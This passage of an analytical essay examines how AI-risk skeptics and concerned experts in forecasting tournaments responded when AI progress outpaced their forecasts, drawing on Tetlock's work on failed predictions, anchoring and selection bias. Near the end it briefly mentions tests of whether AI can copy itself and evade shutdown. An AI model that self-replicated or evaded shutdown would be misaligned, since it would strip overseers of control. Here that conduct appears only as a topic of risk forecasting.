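He has another argument that does depend on the pace of progress. He has long held that models trained mainly on text don't understand the physical world or plan well, and that human-level AI will need different designs. Results such as the Olympiad gold medals are some evidence against this claim, though a mathematics contest is a poor test of physical understanding. He gave the 2024 interview before those medals, so it can't show how he reacted to them.

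The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus came much closer to stating the slow-progress premise. In March 2022 he argued in an essay that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was hitting a wall. He remained doubtful after the 2022 forecasts failed. Todd reports that Marcus called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's advances in mathematics.

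That was a clear miss, but Marcus worried about AI despite doubting its abilities. He signed the same 2023 letter as Bengio. His doubts about reliability gave him a reason for concern, because people can do harm by trusting a system that makes mistakes. If he now decided that AI was more capable than he had thought, he might worry less about its errors and more about its power, so his overall concern could rise, fall or stay the same.

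Marcus's explanation for holding firm rests on his long-standing argument that neural networks need explicit, rule-based reasoning alongside them. When GPT-4 did better on MATH by running computer code, he could fairly say that this supported his view. But support for his theory of how AI should work doesn't justify a forecast that AI wouldn't reach a particular result, since the forecast covered any method.

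In the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. They distinguish what a model can do in a test from what people let it control. Their argument relies heavily on institutions changing slowly, so they can accept rapid gains on benchmarks without giving up anything central to it.

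Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared well after the first forecasts had failed, so it shows what they thought before the more recent results but not before the surprises of 2022 and 2023. If companies and governments quickly handed important decisions to AI, that would undermine their case far more than another gold medal would.

### Why conversions are easier to find

A collection of news stories will overstate how many people changed their minds, because news agencies report when a professor's views change but not when they stay roughly the same. For example, Hamilton (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* that Hinton was having "serious second thoughts".

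Uneven press coverage could make it look as if most skeptics changed their minds when few did. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 skeptics become seriously worried, and the press reports on 60% of them but only 1% of the rest. Readers will hear about 30 people who changed their minds and nine or ten who didn't. About three-quarters of the skeptics they hear about will have changed their minds, compared with 5% of all skeptics.

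LeCun gets plenty of attention without changing his mind, so a skeptic who holds steady can make news if he is famous and argues in public. Quieter people are missing from the record, probably including most of the tournament's superforecasters. Hinton and Bengio, who did change their minds, are also unusual because they helped invent the technology and had to ask whether their life's work was doing harm. Bengio writes openly about how painful that was and about the temptation to look away. A superforecaster with no stake in the field faces less of that kind of pressure, whether to change their mind or to keep their view.

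The date when someone announces a new view can also mislead readers about what changed their mind. When people shortened their timelines in response to METR's report, Mowshowitz, a commentator who largely agreed with the new forecasts, thought many of them were "fixing their failure to update previously" (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). If he is right, the report prompted a change they had had reasons to make for months, and it would be a mistake to credit their new views to the report.

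Experts' views can also change back. Short timelines were in fashion in late 2024. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts doubted them during 2025, then suddenly began predicting in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent. Two quotes could therefore make the same person look like a convert to skepticism if they date from late 2024 and mid-2025, or to alarm if they date from mid-2025 and 2026.

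A new survey of the tournament's participants would avoid much of this selection bias, because it could also reach skeptics who have said nothing in public.

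## Why a low estimate can survive a missed forecast

Suppose someone surveyed the tournament's skeptics again and most of them still gave their 2022 estimates. Some might have had good reasons that never depended on test scores, while others might have disregarded evidence against an estimate they favored. Both groups would give the same answers, so telling them apart would take further evidence, such as whether the same person changed a different forecast.

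Small revisions aren't suspicious in themselves. In the geopolitical tournaments, the most accurate forecasters tended to revise often and by small amounts, but that habit works only for people who keep returning to the question.

### Good reasons to keep a low estimate

Any of these reasons could justify keeping a low estimate after AI beat the forecasts. A skeptic who relies on one should also pass the check beside it.

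| Reason for a low extinction estimate | What to check |
|---|---|
| Killing nearly everyone is very hard | Has their estimate for AI catastrophe risen, even if extinction has not? |
| Institutions respond to warnings | Can they name a response that was faster or stronger than they expected? |
| AI gains power in the economy and the physical world slowly | Does their estimate rise when people put AI in charge of important systems? |
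| Benchmarks don't measure dangerous abilities | Does their estimate rise when tests find dangerous abilities? |
| The estimate for 2100 already allowed for powerful AI | Have their estimates for 2030 and 2050 risen? |

Superforecasters were already writing in 2022 about how difficult it would be to kill everyone, so the argument wasn't invented to explain a missed forecast. But it had only a modest effect on the estimates. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% for an AI catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, which implies roughly an 18% chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. The AI experts' medians of 12% and 3% imply about 25%, so the two groups differed little on this point. These percentages are approximate because the medians come from separate questions. A skeptic who left both estimates unchanged must have had a reason other than the difficulty of killing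 everyone.

Trust in institutions was also a reason for low estimates in 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute still found it among some of LEAP's panelists in 2026. But faster progress leaves institutions less time to adapt, so someone who relies on them should have become more worried, unless the institutions also did better than expected.

Some worried people did think institutions had done better. In the 2023 collaboration, one concerned participant cut their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because the public and leading figures had started taking AI risk seriously. A skeptic who had counted on regulators from the start can't lower their estimate for the same reason, because their 0.1% already assumed that regulators would respond.

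Government action since then fits more than one view. The median expert and the median superforecaster on LEAP both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Panelists who expected this soon pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. Those who expected it later thought that voluntary restraint would replace government action. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order came after the models' release, so it didn't count toward the survey question. It supports the claim that governments will act, but not that they will act before a dangerous model is released.

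AI's slow spread into the economy is less clearly one of the skeptics' original reasons. In 2022, they mainly argued that people would keep AI away from critical systems and that dangerous AI was far off. The idea that very capable AI might take centuries to gain power came out clearly only in the spring of 2023, after GPT-4. In 2026, some LEAP panelists thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. If they are right, AI could be dangerous long before it runs the economy.

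There is better support for the argument that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. At least one team accepted in 2022 that AI had beaten many expert predictions in particular domains, but replied that such progress was not the same as progress toward AGI. Views on benchmarks also seem to explain little of the disagreement about risk. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the superforecasters expected the first Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030. That five-year difference seems unlikely to have produced an eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk.

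The 2023 skeptics had also already allowed for powerful AI. They gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. If all of their 0.12% risk estimate came from those futures, becoming certain that such AI was coming would raise it only to about 0.13% (0.12% / 0.9).

Even so, faster progress should bring the risk closer. Suppose a superforecaster expects the same events as in 2022, but fifteen years sooner. Their new estimate for 2050 should then equal their old estimate for 2065. A straight line between the group's 0.03% for 2050 and 0.38% for 2100 puts 2065 at about 0.14%, so the 2050 estimate should more than quadruple. Extending the same line, the 2100 estimate would rise only to about 0.49%. The 2050 estimate is therefore a much better test of whether a skeptic accounted for the faster progress, although people usually quote the 2100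 estimate.

### What Tetlock found in experts who were wrong

Tetlock had studied how experts react to failed forecasts long before the tournament. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* describes how he followed specialists in real time as events seemed to confirm or refute their predictions. He wanted to know how often those who were wrong defended their beliefs, and how well the defenses worked.

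He needed each expert to say in advance how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence they should have in their view once the outcome is known.

Take an invented specialist in 1988 who is 80% confident that hardliners hold the real power in Moscow. She gives the Communist Party a 20% chance of losing power within five years if she is right, and a 60% chance if the rival view is right. The party then loses power. Her new odds should be

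(80 / 20) × (20 / 60) = 4/3,

which is a confidence of about 57%. If she says 77%, she has moved only 3 of the 23 points that her own answers required.

Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts failed generally lowered their confidence much less than they should have by this standard. An expert who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could defend the forecast as right but early. Another could say that a forecast had almost come true, since the Soviet hardliners' coup of August 1991 might have succeeded. Others dismissed the outcome as a fluke or as irrelevant to their theory.

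Any of these explanations can be correct; the coup, for example, might well have succeeded. But experts offered them selectively, mostly when they had been wrong, and seldom asked whether a successful forecast had been a fluke.

There are reasons to expect better of superforecasters. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. In its summary of his book *Expert Political Judgment*, the investment research firm CXO Advisory reports that hedgehogs were more likely to stick with a position that was already failing. Superforecasters tend to be foxes. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) adds that Tetlock's earlier study wasn't designed to bring out people's best performance. He had to promise his experts anonymity, and there was no formal contest with public winners and losers. Superforecasters, by contrast, earned their title in scored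 contests.

But forecasts of extinction by 2100 won't be scored for a long time, so a superforecaster who makes one risks little more embarrassment than Tetlock's anonymous experts did.

### The same defenses applied to AI

A skeptic who was wrong about timing might say that scaling will still run out, only later than they thought. That could be true, and LEAP's panelists were still forecasting a slowdown in the spring of 2026. To make this another forecast, the skeptic has to give a new date and say what they will conclude if scaling hasn't run out by then, because without a date they can keep the belief indefinitely.

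"Almost right" describes only Hypermind's first miss on MATH, when Minerva's result came right at the deadline. The later misses didn't depend on such close timing.

The claim that a missed forecast is irrelevant is the hardest defense to judge, because it sounds just like the legitimate argument that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. It helps to check whether skeptics made the claim before or after the result. In the spring of 2023, the skeptics said that advances in mathematics and programming would barely change their risk estimates. This was an advance commitment for the Olympiad gold of 2025 and the Navier–Stokes solution of 2026, but it could have been an excuse for Minerva and GPT-4, which had already appeared.

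In 2022, skeptics cited 75 years of overoptimistic predictions as a reason to expect slow progress. If AI had then stalled at 50% on MATH, many would presumably have cited that too. To be consistent, they have to treat AI's successes as relevant evidence as well.

### Looking for evidence that agrees

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for confirming evidence, which could also explain why four months of argument changed so little. The researchers say the lack of agreement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but people who start far apart can follow the theorem perfectly and still not converge. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% and a worried person at 25% both accept a finding that is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The skeptic should move to about 0.3% and the worried person to 50%, which doubles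 the gap between them from about 25 percentage points to about 50.

The case for a biased search therefore has to rest on other evidence. Karger and colleagues point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts and overestimated how worried other people were. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one participant who had spent so much time on the forum LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who considered recent AI advances hype. He admitted that he was unprepared to argue with them.

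This evidence is all about worried people, so it doesn't show that a biased search for support kept the skeptics' estimates low. Researchers could test this fairly by describing a study to both camps without its result, asking how much each possible result should matter, and then revealing the actual result. If it goes against them, people who are searching for support will give the study less weight than they said they would.

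Fatigue is another possible explanation. Some participants later said that effort had declined by the time the two groups met, and that comment threads were a poor way to argue about such a complicated subject. The 2023 collaboration addressed many of these problems. Moderators ran about 35 one-hour video calls between opponents, and most of the skeptics attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The estimates still hardly changed. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have brought agreement where 50 to 100 had not.

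### Staying close to the first number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen or given. Someone who starts at 0.1% can feel that moving to 0.2% is bold because it doubles the estimate, even when the evidence supports 2%.

The 2023 answers are weak evidence of anchoring, since people who think longer usually move further from their starting point. The skeptics' one-hour answer about dangerous abilities was four times their ten-minute answer. But the concerned group's longer answer about AI-caused disasters was closer to its usual estimate, so the pattern isn't consistent.

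In 2022, anchoring could also have raised most superforecasters' estimates, because the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%.

An experiment could test whether skeptics' estimates reflect anchoring or a considered view. Researchers could ask some skeptics for a percentage and others for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, without reminding anyone of their earlier answer. If the two groups gave very different estimates, the earlier answers probably depended more on the question's format than on the skeptics' reasons.

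### A new premise under an old number

A skeptic can also accept that one reason has failed, find another and leave the estimate where it was. Multiplication shows why this should arouse suspicion. Suppose someone thinks that dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving this century, a 10% chance of gaining enough power to threaten everyone if it arrives, and a 5% chance of then causing extinction. The total is

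20% × 10% × 5% = 0.1%.

Progress persuades them to raise the 20% to 80%, which should raise the total from 0.1% to 0.4%. To get back to 0.1%, they would have to cut the chance of AI gaining power from 10% to 2.5%. They might have learned something that justifies the cut, but it would be quite a coincidence if it exactly offset the increase.

The skeptics as a group may have changed their reasoning while keeping a low estimate. In 2022, teams with low forecasts doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. By May 2023, the 11 skeptics expected very capable AI this century and a long delay afterward. This doesn't prove that any one person's reasoning changed, because the 2022 reasons come from whole teams and the 11 skeptics may have expected a long delay after AGI from the beginning.

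Skeptics may also have learned that greater ability gives an AI less power than it seems to. GPT-4 did well on many exams without putting many people out of work, which is some evidence for this.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the skeptics as tending to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which would make such switches easy. That assumption can support the belief that AI will arrive slowly and, when that fails, the belief that it will spread slowly. This reasoning isn't dishonest, but because both beliefs depend on the same assumption, skeptics should trust it a little less each time one of its predictions fails, instead of making the next prediction with the same confidence.

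Asking forecasters for the probability of each premise at both dates would reveal a switch in their reasons for a low estimate. Good Judgment asked for separate probabilities once, for Carlsmith's six premises. If one probability falls just enough to cancel another's rise, the forecaster should be able to say what they learned that lowered it.

### Two people with the same number

The clearest test compares people's later estimates with the conditional estimates they gave earlier. Suppose two skeptics, Nora and Paul, both estimated in early 2023 that AI had a 0.2% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of winning Olympiad gold by the end of 2025.

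Nora says that a gold medal wouldn't change her estimate, because her doubts are about whether AI could get control of factories and armies. Paul says it would raise his to 2%, because he doesn't think AI can really reason. His answers imply that without a medal his estimate should fall to

(0.2% − 0.05 × 2%) / 0.95 ≈ 0.11%.

AI wins gold in July 2025. A year later, Nora and Paul both still say 0.2%.

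Nora has done what she said she would, but Paul's estimate is a tenth of the figure he committed himself to. He might still have a good reason: governments may have since done something that he thinks cuts the risk tenfold, or he may now see that his 2023 answer was careless. But he needs to say which, and he can't claim that he never thought the Olympiad mattered.

Passing this test shows only that Nora's unchanged number fits her stated reasons. She could still be wrong about AI. She would fail the test if she panicked and raised her estimate to 2% after the medal, even though people worried about AI might praise her for it.

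The Forecasting Research Institute published anonymized data of this kind from real forecasters in the 2023 collaboration. Its example is a participant called Eve, who put the risk of AI doom at 3%. She gave a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, and said her estimate would still be 3% if that happened. Keeping it at 3% after such an attack would therefore be consistent with what she said beforehand and wouldn't show that she had ignored the attack, but if she raised it to 10%, she should explain what she had overlooked.

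The test is less reliable for a group. If half of the skeptics gave higher estimates than they had said they would and half gave lower ones, the median would not show it.

### Worried people and the same tests

Concerned experts were also hard to persuade. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk halved during the tournament, but half of the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may not have changed their estimates much. In 2023 the concerned group's average fell only from 28.4% to 23.8%. One participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species died out once humans arrived. This evidence was relevant because many in the group reasoned that less intelligent species tend to fare badly when a more intelligent one appears.

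None of the 11 raised their estimate, although GPT-4 had just come out. They could reasonably say they had expected AI to improve quickly, just as skeptics claim to have allowed for powerful AI by 2100, but they too should be able to show an earlier forecast of rapid improvement. Someone who expected a takeover by a certain year, and postpones the date when nothing happens, also needs to say what would count against the new date.

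The concerned group's estimate also hardly depended on whether tests showed that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, while the skeptics' estimate differed tenfold between the two results. An estimate near 25% cannot rise tenfold, but it could fall a long way. Even so, years of negative tests would apparently reassure this group very little.

Self-selection may explain part of the experts' high starting point, since people who think the danger is negligible seldom make it their job. The organizers advertised the tournament in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worried about AI. Among the participating experts, 44% reported spending more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

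A tournament's median can differ greatly from the field's if some researchers are more likely to join than others. Suppose 20% of researchers in a field put the risk at 10% and the other 80% put it at 1%. If the more worried group is eight times as likely to join, it will make up two-thirds of the participants (0.2 × 8 = 1.6, against 0.8), and the tournament's median will be 10% instead of the field's 1%.

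Selection could also explain why the experts didn't change their estimates. Someone who has spent years on the arguments for AI risk has probably heard most of the replies, and would hear little new in four more months. The same goes for a superforecaster who has rejected those arguments many times.

The organizers may already have the data to partly check whether worried experts were more likely to stay, because the advertisement asked everyone interested to answer questions about their views on existential risk before the tournament began. They could compare the experts who finished with those who dropped out, or who applied but never took part. This comparison wouldn't cover experts who never applied.
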